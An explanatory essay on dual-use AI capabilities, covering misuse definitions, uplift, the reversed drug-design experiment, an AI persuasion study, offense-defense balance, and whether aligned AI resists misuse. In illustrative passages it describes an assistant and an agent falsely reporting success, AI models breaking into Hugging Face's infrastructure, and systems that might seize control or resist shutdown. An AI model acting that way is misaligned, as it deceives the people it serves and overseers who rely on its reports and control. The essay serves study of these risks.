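# Dual-use AI capabilities: misuse risk and the case for auditing more than alignment

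## What does it mean to call an AI capability dual-use?

A dual-use capability is something an AI system can do that is of real use for both beneficial and harmful purposes. A system that finds security flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to exploit them. Similarly, the ability to design molecules can be used to discover drugs or make poisons, and persuasive writing can support a vaccination campaign or a fraud. The term comes up most often for general-purpose models, the large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, because a single model can do all of these things for anyone who asks. Companies, governments and auditors use the term when they decide what a model should refuse, who should have access to it and what outsiders should check. They took it from two older fields, export control and biology, where it had different meanings.

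### From export licences to laboratories

In export control, a dual-use item is equipment, material or technology with both civilian and military applications. For example, the image intensifiers in soldiers' night-vision goggles are also useful to wildlife photographers and fire crews. During the world wars, German industry used its skill at making clockwork motors for wind-up toys to make fuzes for shells. Governments control dual-use goods by listing them and requiring a licence to export them, which suits physical items that customs officers can count and handle. China's list has around 800 items.

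Biologists gave the term a different meaning. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) described the dilemma that techniques that had transformed medicine and farming could also help someone build a new generation of biological weapons. California Healthline's *National Research Council Calls for More Oversight of Biotechnology Research* quoted a shorter version from the geneticist Gerald Fink: "the technology that protects us can also be used to cause harm." The distinction here is between legitimate use and attack, rather than civilian and military use, and the attacker may well be a civilian.

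The focus of control had also shifted from goods to knowledge. The National Research Council named seven types of "experiments of concern", including making an infectious agent more lethal and making vaccines ineffective. It proposed that the biosafety committees already overseeing genetic-engineering work at about 400 American institutions approve such studies in advance. It also conceded that rules for American researchers alone would achieve little because biological information and tools had already spread widely.

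US officials later wrote the idea into policy as "dual use research of concern". ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the preparedness arm of the US health department, gives the 2012 definition, which covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat. Almost any finding about a pathogen could help an attacker a little, so whether research meets the definition depends mostly on the words "reasonably", "directly" and "significant".

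In July 2026 the White House replaced the federal policy on dual-use research. The U.S. Government's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) has two categories, neither of which has "dual use" in its name. One is "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and the other is "international research of concern". CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists the 2024 dual-use policy among the frameworks that the new one replaces. According to Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, officials will now look at the potential consequences of the research, whereas the earlier rules rested on a limited list of regulated pathogens. AI has never had a comparable list to start from.

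### The term reaches AI

The best-known application of the term to AI is in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Brundage, Avin and colleagues wrote that AI "is dual-use in the same sense that human intelligence is". People use intelligence for both benign and harmful tasks, so a technology that automates intelligent work will automate some of each. Many individual tasks can also serve either purpose. A program that examines software for vulnerabilities can be used for attack or defense, and a drone that delivers parcels needs much the same abilities as one that delivers explosives. They concluded that AI researchers may not be able simply to avoid work that others can use for harm.

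The 26 authors, who came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to let more people carry out familiar attacks, to make some new attacks possible and to change what a typical attack looks like. Their clearest example is spear phishing, a fraud in which the attacker studies one victim and writes to her as a friend or colleague would. It works better than sending a generic message to many strangers, but it takes skilled labour, so fraudsters have had to choose between quality and quantity. Software that does the research and the writing eases that trade-off. Brundage and colleagues based these expectations on general properties of AI systems (they are fast, cheap to copy and quick to spread) and illustrated them with invented scenarios.

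The comparison with human intelligence is hard to dispute, but it is too general to settle much. If AI as a whole is dual-use, the label cannot help a developer decide which abilities to worry about, since even spelling and arithmetic are useful to criminals. Biologists had the same problem and narrowed their term to "dual-use research of concern." AI developers can similarly ask how much each capability would help someone cause harm.

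### Items, findings and capabilities

Someone who wants to misuse a dual-use item has to get hold of the object, whereas a finding is knowledge that nobody can recall after publication, which explains why the National Research Council wanted review before the experiment. A capability differs from both because it is something a system does on request. A reader of a published finding still needs the skill to apply it, but someone who asks a model for working code gets the code without having to learn to write it. The company that runs the model can also serve some customers and refuse others, or withdraw the capability altogether, which no journal can do with an article. A developer largely gives up that control by releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because the capability then can't be recalled, much like a published finding.

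A general-purpose model has many dual-use capabilities because nobody picks its tasks one by one. Unlike the maker of a narrow tool, who decides what the tool is for, the developer of a general model trains it on a very broad range of data and learns much of what it can do afterwards, by testing. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) lists this generality first among the difficulties of managing misuse: people use such models in domains the developer never considered, which makes abuse hard to foresee. A model's size and the amount of computing used to train it also don't predict its capabilities very precisely.

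### A legal definition

The Biden administration gave American policy its own term, "dual-use foundation model", in an executive order of 2023. To qualify, a model had to meet several conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from the data themselves without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
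- People can apply it across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; carrying out powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities; and evading human control by deception.

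These conditions don't mention benefits. "Dual-use" here signals danger, and the good uses are assumed. The example of evading human control doesn't require a malicious user, so the order put misuse and loss of control under one label. The size threshold also left out small specialised models, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that people can misuse many of these too.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition remains in the Institute's document, also called NIST AI 800-1 after the federal standards agency that housed the Institute. The Institute issued the document that same month as a second draft for public comment, and its guidelines are voluntary. The definition is based on what a model can do, so the glossary counts a model even when it reaches users with safeguards meant to block the unsafe capabilities.

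### Misuse and the other ways AI causes harm

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. Brundage and colleagues used the same words in their 2018 report, but added in brackets that the outcomes are harmful from the victim's point of view. Without this qualification, someone has to decide whose view of harm counts. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge this, calling misuse an "undeniably contentious and political concept" because what counts as harm depends on values. They try to keep to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

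Their own examples, which include facial recognition in the persecution of China's Uyghur population and autonomous weapons on the battlefield, show the limits of that approach, because in both cases the people giving the orders would describe the purpose as security or defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, instead defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing a system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company deciding whom to block, but it excludes a developer that uses its own system to cause harm. An auditor may be examining such a developer, and so is better served by the broader definition of misuse as intentional use by any person or group to cause harm.

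Shah and colleagues divide the harm that AI may do into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. A bank's customer assistant can illustrate all four.

| Area | What drives the harm | What happens at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user with bad intent | A swindler has the assistant draft letters that trick pensioners into moving their savings. |
| Mistake, or accident | A complicated world | The assistant misreads a decimal point and pays a bill ten times over, with no sign of the error in the information it has. |
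| Misalignment | A system that acts against its developer's intent | Training rewarded high satisfaction scores, and the assistant now tells customers that it has settled complaints which its own records show as open. |
| Structural harm | Incentives and interactions among many parties | Hundreds of banks' assistants sell the same shares at the same sign of trouble, each one sensibly, and together they cause a crash. |

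The division is useful in practice because each area calls for different remedies. Vetting customers and monitoring accounts may stop the swindler, but they do nothing about a badly trained assistant, and no single bank can prevent the crash by fixing its own software. Shah and colleagues say that the areas overlap and do not cover everything, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of its parameters.

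### Alignment, evaluation, uplift, marginal risk and audit

**Alignment** aims to make AI systems "behave in line with human intentions and values", according to a common definition quoted in *Position* (2026). For example, an assistant with intent alignment that is asked to shorten a letter tries to keep the writer's meaning, because the writer wants it kept. The definition doesn't specify whether the intentions that count are those of the user, the developer or everyone affected. The person or group whose intentions count is the alignment target. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar and colleagues, 2024) takes the developer as the default target and treats the question of whose values a model should follow as a separate, unsolved problem.

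Alignment and capability are separate properties. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) notes that dangerous capabilities need not be misaligned in themselves, although a catastrophe would depend on them. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), whether better alignment makes misuse more likely is an empirical question that definitions cannot answer.

A **capability evaluation** tests the most a model can do, including on tasks it would normally refuse. For example, an evaluator might plant a security flaw and a hidden string of text on a practice computer, then check whether the model can retrieve the text. When the real task would be too dangerous, evaluators use a harmless one that requires similar skills. Developers can use a low score to argue that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm and so needs no special safeguards.

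**Uplift** is how much better a person does at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. If 40 of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 55 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Organisations define the word differently, so two reports of uplift may have measured different things. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the policy institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute means the help bad actors would get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the term, and has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human participants in the comparison.

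**Marginal risk** is the risk a system adds to what existing technology already makes possible. Instructions that any library holds add little when a chatbot repeats them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute treats risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how large it would be, and it stresses that serious harm usually takes a chain of tasks, of which a model helps with only some. A small calculation shows why uplift and marginal risk can come apart. Suppose a harmful plan has three independent steps, and a person working without AI has a 0.5 chance of completing one of them and a 0.1 chance at each of the other two. The whole plan succeeds with probability

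$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.005,$$

or 1 in 200. A model that makes the easiest step certain raises this to

$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

or 1 in 100. On the assisted step the uplift is 50 percentage points, while for the plan as a whole it is half a point. But the chance of harm has also doubled, and that matters a great deal if many people try or if one success would be a catastrophe. Two people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether the added risk is large.

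An **audit** is an independent check. In a frontier AI audit, outsiders use non-public information to test a developer's claims and practices on safety and security. For example, they might read the logs behind a published test result and rerun a sample. An alignment audit more narrowly checks whether a model pursues goals or shows behaviour its developers did not intend. A model could pass an alignment audit and still have every capability an intruder would want.

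### Concern ahead of evidence

When Anwar and colleagues reviewed the field in April 2024, it had most of this vocabulary but lacked the measurements. They wrote that concerns about malicious use recurred throughout the literature, but that there was a significant gap between those general statements and rigorous research. This left researchers with a poor understanding of which risks arose in which settings, and that held back the design of safeguards.

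Anwar and colleagues surveyed the evidence available at the time. In biology, a few studies suggested that language models helped people with little background make progress towards dangerous work, while others found the models no more helpful than an internet search. None of the studies was conclusive, and all had few participants and used models without specialised tools or adaptation. In cybersecurity, people had used models to create new attacks, but generally only if they already had some expertise. Defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws, so the net effect was unclear. Anwar and colleagues asked for tests of how much models help people in working laboratories, with advice from clinical trial specialists, and for studies of how much they help professional hackers.

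## Why does the same capability serve both helpful and harmful ends?

A capability can be dual-use for several reasons, and which safeguards could work depends largely on the reason. Drug-design software needs a measure of toxicity to avoid poisons, and anyone who controls the software can use the same measure to look for them. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders do much of the same work. An email or an argument can be harmless as a piece of writing and cause harm only through how someone uses it.

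### Reversing an objective

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for new drugs. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference invited the company to speak about how people could misuse this technology. Its researchers said they had never considered this before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*. To prepare, they tried misusing their own software.

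The company already had a program that proposes new molecules and scores them, normally deducting points for predicted toxicity. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues reversed that part of the score in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), so that predicted toxicity earned points. Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) reported that the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's toxicity threshold in under six hours. The molecules included a known nerve agent and new compounds that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

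This was uncomfortably close to the company's everyday work. The researchers had used the same software to look for treatments for diseases such as Alzheimer's, and Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* notes that those drugs act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The toxicity figures are a model's predictions, and Urbina and colleagues call their result a "computational proof". Some of the publicity omitted this distinction. The announcement from King's College London, where one of the authors works, describes 40,000 molecules "that were highly toxic", though nobody had measured their toxicity. Anyone using such a list would still have to find out which predictions were right, then make and handle a dangerous substance. Known nerve agents are also already lethal enough, so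 a list of new ones may add little to what a poisoner can do. The experiment is good evidence that the design step is easy to reverse, but much weaker evidence of how far that step brings anyone towards a weapon.

The same reversal is possible in any system that can accurately measure what it should avoid. A route planner that can keep a commuter off steep hills can also find steep hills for a cyclist in training. Removing the measure rarely solves the problem, because a drug-design program that cannot predict toxicity will propose poisons by accident.

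People can also use a detector of harmful content to make that content harder to detect. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built to write fake news articles so that others could learn to guard against them. When the team used its fake news detector to screen Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make a detector freely available.

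### Shared steps

A programmer who wants to repair a software flaw has to find it first, and so does an intruder who wants to exploit it. They read the same code and look for the same mistakes, so the same skill serves either purpose without modification. Both may write a short program that triggers the flaw, the intruder to get in and the programmer to confirm that the flaw is real and the repair works.

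Helpful and harmful uses also overlap after an attack, when defenders may need a model to analyze the attacker's commands. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands. The company then ran the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and says it finished in hours what would usually take days.

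OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that the intruders were its own models, which it was evaluating at the time. That makes the break-in a poor example of misuse, since nobody had set out to harm Hugging Face. But the responders would have had the same difficulty with a human intruder's commands.

Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, calls this the asymmetry problem. An incident responder and an attacker can submit the same file, so a filter that examines only the file cannot distinguish between them. Siddik cautions that responders and attackers don't necessarily make the same requests in practice, and that one company's account cannot show that commercial models generally fail responders.

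A request usually contains more than a file. A responder might ask what a script did last Tuesday, while an intruder might ask why it isn't working. These clues help, but users choose their own words, and Siddik points out that a stated purpose doesn't prove a person's role. The proof has to come from elsewhere, such as a check on the account holder's identity and employer.

### Harmless output, harmful use

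A phishing email persuades its recipient to open an attachment or follow a link. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use this example in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails from public information about a particular person. Such an email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask her to open a document, as her real colleagues' emails do every week. The malicious part is the document or web page, which the model writing the email never receives.

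The harm in an intimate image also depends on context, because the same picture may be harmless if the person in it consented and seriously abusive if she did not. Narayanan and Kapoor originally treated non-consensual imagery as an exception to their argument, because a model could simply be trained to refuse it. They changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented, so it must refuse all intimate imagery in order to refuse the abusive requests. Many developers do this, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the trade-off is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

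Disinformation doesn't require false statements. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false content did. A model that wrote only true statements could therefore still help a propagandist by accurately summarising news stories, to which the propagandist could add misleading context.

### Persuasion

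Persuasion is probably the broadest case, because campaigners, doctors, charities and swindlers all depend on it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how good AI systems have become at persuading people. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations, and registered their plans before collecting the data.

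In the experiments on opinions, each participant rated a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. Software assigned the participant at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation about a non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants then rated the statement again. On average, the AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation, and no group of human persuaders moved it as far.

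| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Shift beyond the control, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | No preparation, £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of live practice, prizes of up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Chose the topics, about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
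| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics, £140 an hour | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they did about one point better, which could easily be chance. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. But when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

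The researchers think the AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it gives. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is only a correlation, because the researchers changed length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims by itself. Still, the results suggest that accuracy gives an honest persuader little advantage.

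In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI raised 21p more.

These effects mostly faded. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who answered again about their opinions, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, and people who have to be talked into listening may be much harder to persuade. So the study establishes an advantage for the AI in a particular setting, but it shouldn't be read as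 a forecast of election results.

It is still a clear example of dual use. A swindler could use the fundraising conversation for a bogus charity and change little except the name, because the fraud lies in who receives the money. Conversations that change people's beliefs are also dual use. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies led by Thomas Costello. In the 2024 study, conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and in the 2026 study, conversations with AI convinced people to believe them.

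### The missing-context argument

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from cases like these that whether a request is misuse often depends on facts outside the request, such as what the attachment contains or where the money goes. The requester decides which of these facts the model receives, and someone with bad intentions will leave out the incriminating ones. The model then has the same information about the honest request and the dishonest one, so it must answer both or refuse both. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that "can't be used for bad things."

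A model that obeyed its rules perfectly would still write the email to the recipient with the deadline, because that email breaks no rule. This problem is therefore separate from people tricking models into breaking their rules, which developers might eventually fix.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also think reviewing accounts after the fact is promising. An analyst who looks at hundreds of requests from one customer has far more evidence than a model has when responding to just one, and can sometimes compare the requests with an actual attack.

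They allow some exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children or reproduce copyrighted text from memory, because these outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say that training models to refuse has some use, but they object to treating it as the main defence.

In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) agrees with many of the essay's points but thinks it still goes too far. He says it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and at other times on the wider system or the setting where people use it. He adds that finding the best place takes skill and care, and that blanket statements excluding either option are unhelpful.

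The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since both sides accept that models should refuse some things. What remains is how to decide which. Narayanan and Kapoor point towards an answer when they say that intimate imagery differs from email in the relative cost of wrong refusals and wrong answers. One can write this down. Take a set of requests that look alike to the model. Let $p$ be the share of them that are harmful, $H$ the extra harm from answering a harmful one, and $B$ the benefit of answering a legitimate one. Refusing them all is better than answering them all if

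$$pH > (1-p)B.$$

Suppose that one request in a thousand for a workplace email comes from a fraudster. A blanket refusal makes sense only if helping him does more than 999 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good. Since he could write a passable email himself, the extra harm is usually modest. For intimate images, the harmful share is presumably higher and the harm to each victim is severe, while a user who is refused loses fairly little. Sexual images of children have no legitimate benefit to weigh. These quantities are hard to measure, and people will disagree about $B$ in particular, but the rule at least makes clear what they disagree about.

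The missing-context argument is strongest for the phishing email, the fundraising appeal and the attack log, where harmful and legitimate requests look alike and legitimate users need the answers. O'Keefe's position is stronger for imagery, where the loss from refusing a whole category is tolerable, and for requests that reveal their purpose.

The drug-design experiment fits neither argument neatly. The researchers changed the scoring rule of a program they owned, rather than asking a model for poisons and getting an answer it should have refused to give. The new rule left little doubt about the purpose of the search. A company that offers such a program online could prevent customers from changing that part of the score, which is a control on the wider system, but this wouldn't stop someone who has a copy of the program.

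Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 argument may apply less well to newer systems, because it assumes a model that produces one piece of text and has no information about the rest of the plan. They mention, as something to watch for, a system that could gather information on a victim, write the email, take over the account, steal data and hide the traces. A model that did all of this for one user would have most of the missing context. Attackers could still withhold that context by giving the model only part of the job, but they would then have to do more of the work themselves. The argument therefore gets weaker as users hand over longer tasks, though it still applies.

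### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

A dual-use capability may or may not make the world more dangerous on balance, because if attackers and defenders both get better tools, either side might benefit more.

People who work in computer security often assume that openness favours defence. In 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Other researchers objected that disclosing a danger is how it gets fixed, as with software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that this reasoning often doesn't carry over to AI research.

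Much depends on how easily a defence spreads. Programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver the repair to millions of machines. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems, published by a researcher in 2003, that let the holder of one ordinary key work out the key to every door in the building. The only complete remedy was to give up the master key, and each building had to deal with the problem separately. Some viruses are harder still to defend against because nobody has managed to make a vaccine.

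Social habits may be the hardest thing to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The fraud worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that a software update cannot change. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor ordinary calls and put up with false alarms.

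The effect of a new capability also depends on who could have managed without it. Shevlane and Dafoe think that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply a discovery but not enough to make it themselves. A less skilled attacker may therefore gain much more from a paper, especially one with working code, than a large technology company whose own AI researchers could have written it. AI systems that apply discoveries for their users should extend the zone to people with even less skill, including defenders such as the staff of a small hospital with no security team.

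Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research helps misuse more than protection in a significant fraction of cases. Their paper is theoretical and considers only how publication affects security, not the other benefits of open science. Unlike a researcher who publishes, a company that runs a model can give defenders access first.

What happens as both sides invest more is a separate matter, which Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, treat mathematically. They write the expected success of an attack as $F(A,D)$, where $A$ is what the attacker invests and $D$ what the defender invests. One of their measures of the balance is

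$$R_{S^*}(D) = \frac{D}{\min\{A : F(A,D)=S^*\}},$$

the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that achieves some chosen level of success $S^*$. A higher number means an easier attack. Another measure fixes the ratio between the two investments and asks how well the attacker does.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more, although earlier writers had often treated it as constant. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, it doesn't follow that overcoming $2 million of defences takes $6 million. Their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws both suggest that growing investment on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels of investment, more effort helps the attacker find places that the defender has left uncovered, but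 eventually the defender covers nearly everything. They compare this to a border wall, which is far more than twice as useful when it covers the whole border as when it covers half, because an army can walk around a wall that covers only half.

A similar small calculation shows how this could work with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and intruders and defenders each independently find the same share of them. The defenders publish a fix for every flaw they find. The table gives the average number of unfixed flaws on a given computer that intruders know about.

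| Share of flaws that each side finds | Open flaws known to intruders if every computer has every fix | If a computer has each fix with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 99% | 1 | 40 |

When every computer gets every fix, better tools for finding flaws hurt defenders up to the halfway point and help them after it. When many computers miss their fixes, defenders get almost no benefit from better tools. Finding flaws is then no longer what limits them, and they would do better to work on getting fixes installed.

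It also matters who gets better tools first. Suppose a computer has 100 flaws, and intruders and defenders search for them independently. If intruders can find half the flaws while defenders still find a tenth, intruders will know about 45 that remain open after every available fix is installed. If defenders have the better tools instead, that number is 5. This is a strong reason to give defenders a head start, but only where they can use the time. A few months may be enough to repair a browser, but people can't change how they recognise voices that quickly.

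The calculation leaves out a lot. Programmers keep adding flaws as they write new code, which could stop defenders from ever covering everything. But if attackers and defenders use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours defenders who act promptly. Measurements of what current models can do in cybersecurity will be better evidence than the theory of which side has the advantage.

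Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to matter here because it will, in effect, multiply the number of flaws each side can discover. They don't claim that defence eventually wins in every domain. The conditions for their pattern probably don't hold for missile defence, for example, though they may for drone swarms.

Persuasion also looks hard to defend against. It is hard to say what covering every gap would mean when the target is a person's opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research has not found that labelling AI-written messages, an obvious defence, makes them less persuasive. They see reach as a greater obstacle, since a persuader still has to get past platforms' account checks and then find someone willing to talk for a quarter of an hour.

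## Would a perfectly aligned AI system still be open to misuse?

Much of the misuse described so far involves software that works properly. A model that writes a phishing email does what its user asked, and so does a drug-design program after someone reverses its score. Making AI systems follow people's intentions more faithfully therefore won't necessarily prevent misuse, and it could make some misuse easier. Whether a perfectly aligned system would still be open to misuse depends mainly on whose intentions it follows.

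### Four cases

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". The definition only requires the system to try, so it can still fail, for example by misreading a timetable and booking the wrong train. The definition also places no conditions on what "you" want. Christiano doesn't present alignment as the answer to every danger. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he calls his conception of the problem "slightly narrow" and says that his estimate of the risk leaves out much of what worries people about AI.

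Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to copy her company's customer records to another computer. She may want a backup, or she may want to sell the records to a fraudster. The agent may or may not follow her wishes.

| | She wants a backup | She wants to sell the records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows her | It makes the copy, and the company has its backup. | It makes the copy just as well, and the fraudster gets the records. |
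| The agent does not follow her | It reports success without copying anything, because its training rewarded reports of success. | It refuses because the developer trained it to ask for authorisation, or it reports success without copying anything. |

The fraudster gets the records only when the agent works well. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that human misuse causing much larger harms may also start with a system that works exactly as intended.

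When an agent doesn't follow a dishonest manager, how reliably it protects the customers depends on the reason. An agent that falsely reports success protects them only by luck, and it will let down an honest manager in the same way. An agent that refuses protects them reliably, at least if it can tell what the manager is doing. If the manager is the alignment target, both agents are misaligned, because neither is trying to do what she wants. If the target is the developer, an aligned agent should refuse.

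A system perfectly aligned with its user is open to misuse by any user. A system perfectly aligned with its developer can refuse users, but it offers no protection from the developer. The remaining possibility is a system aligned with everyone its actions affect, and philosophers disagree about how much that would help.

### The argument from obedience

In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that aligned AI would be dangerous precisely because it obeys. His subject was artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning hypothetical future AI that surpasses people in virtually every kind of intellectual work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the argument in *Misalignment or misuse?*, and it has three steps:

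1. A completely aligned AGI, by definition, tries to do whatever its operators want.
2. AGI would be so capable that a few operators who controlled it could have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today".
3. Operators who wanted to dominate everyone else could therefore use the AGI to do so, and it would not resist.

An AGI that ignored its operators would be of little use for such a plan. But many researchers expect that a very capable system with the wrong goals would try to take control itself, because power and resources help with almost any goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this tension between the risks of misuse and AI takeover the AGI alignment dilemma. They think both dangers are serious, but they don't accept that the definition of alignment makes the dilemma inescapable.

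Their answer depends on the alignment target. Call the target $A$, and let $M$ be everyone with moral standing, that is, everyone whose interests matter morally. The system gives no weight to the interests of

$$M \setminus A,$$

the members of $M$ who are not in $A$. If $A$ is the board of one company, this includes almost everybody. If $A$ is the whole of $M$, nobody is left out, and Friederich's conclusion no longer follows from the definition.

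This is a sound reply to an argument from definitions, but a system that weighed everyone's interests would refuse to help its operators dominate other people, so it would no longer do whatever they wanted. Friederich could fairly answer that he was talking about a different kind of alignment. Somebody would also have to decide how the system should weigh, for example, a landlord's interests against a tenant's, and that person would hold some of the power that a broad alignment target ought to spread among everyone.

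It is also unclear who would build such a system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that companies have a financial incentive to align AI with paying users, and that companies and governments have reasons to favour their own interests.

### Partial alignment and changing goals

Alignment can also be partial. A system might share enough human goals not to try to take over, without being obedient enough for anyone to use it in a catastrophic plan. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want researchers to look for such systems. But a partially aligned system might also follow instructions well enough to help a criminal, without reliably refusing harmful requests, and still be misaligned enough to pose some risk of a takeover.

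They also distinguish between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its target's current goals and keeps them even if the target's goals change, while a dynamically aligned system updates its goals to match.

Suppose a city council uses an AI system to run the water supply and the power grid. A mayor with dictatorial ambitions later takes control of the council and wants to cut off districts that oppose him. A system with dynamic alignment to the council would help him. One with static alignment would keep trying to supply every district, as the old council wanted, but it would resist the change just as much if an honest new council had good reasons for it.

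Dynamic alignment allows longer and more sophisticated misuse, because the system keeps following the plan as it develops. Static alignment makes such plans harder, but it can turn into misalignment as people's goals change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not settle which kind current training produces. Teaching a model to follow arbitrary instructions seems to produce dynamic alignment, since its behaviour should change with each new instruction, whereas training it on a fixed set of preferences seems to produce the static kind.

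Corrigibility, a common goal in AI safety, can also leave a system open to misuse. A corrigible system lets people correct it after they have built it, which is valuable if its goals turn out to be wrong. But whoever controls the corrections can also give it worse goals. Researchers usually worry that a system that protects its goals from change might resist being shut down, but the same tendency could make it harder for a thief to retrain it.

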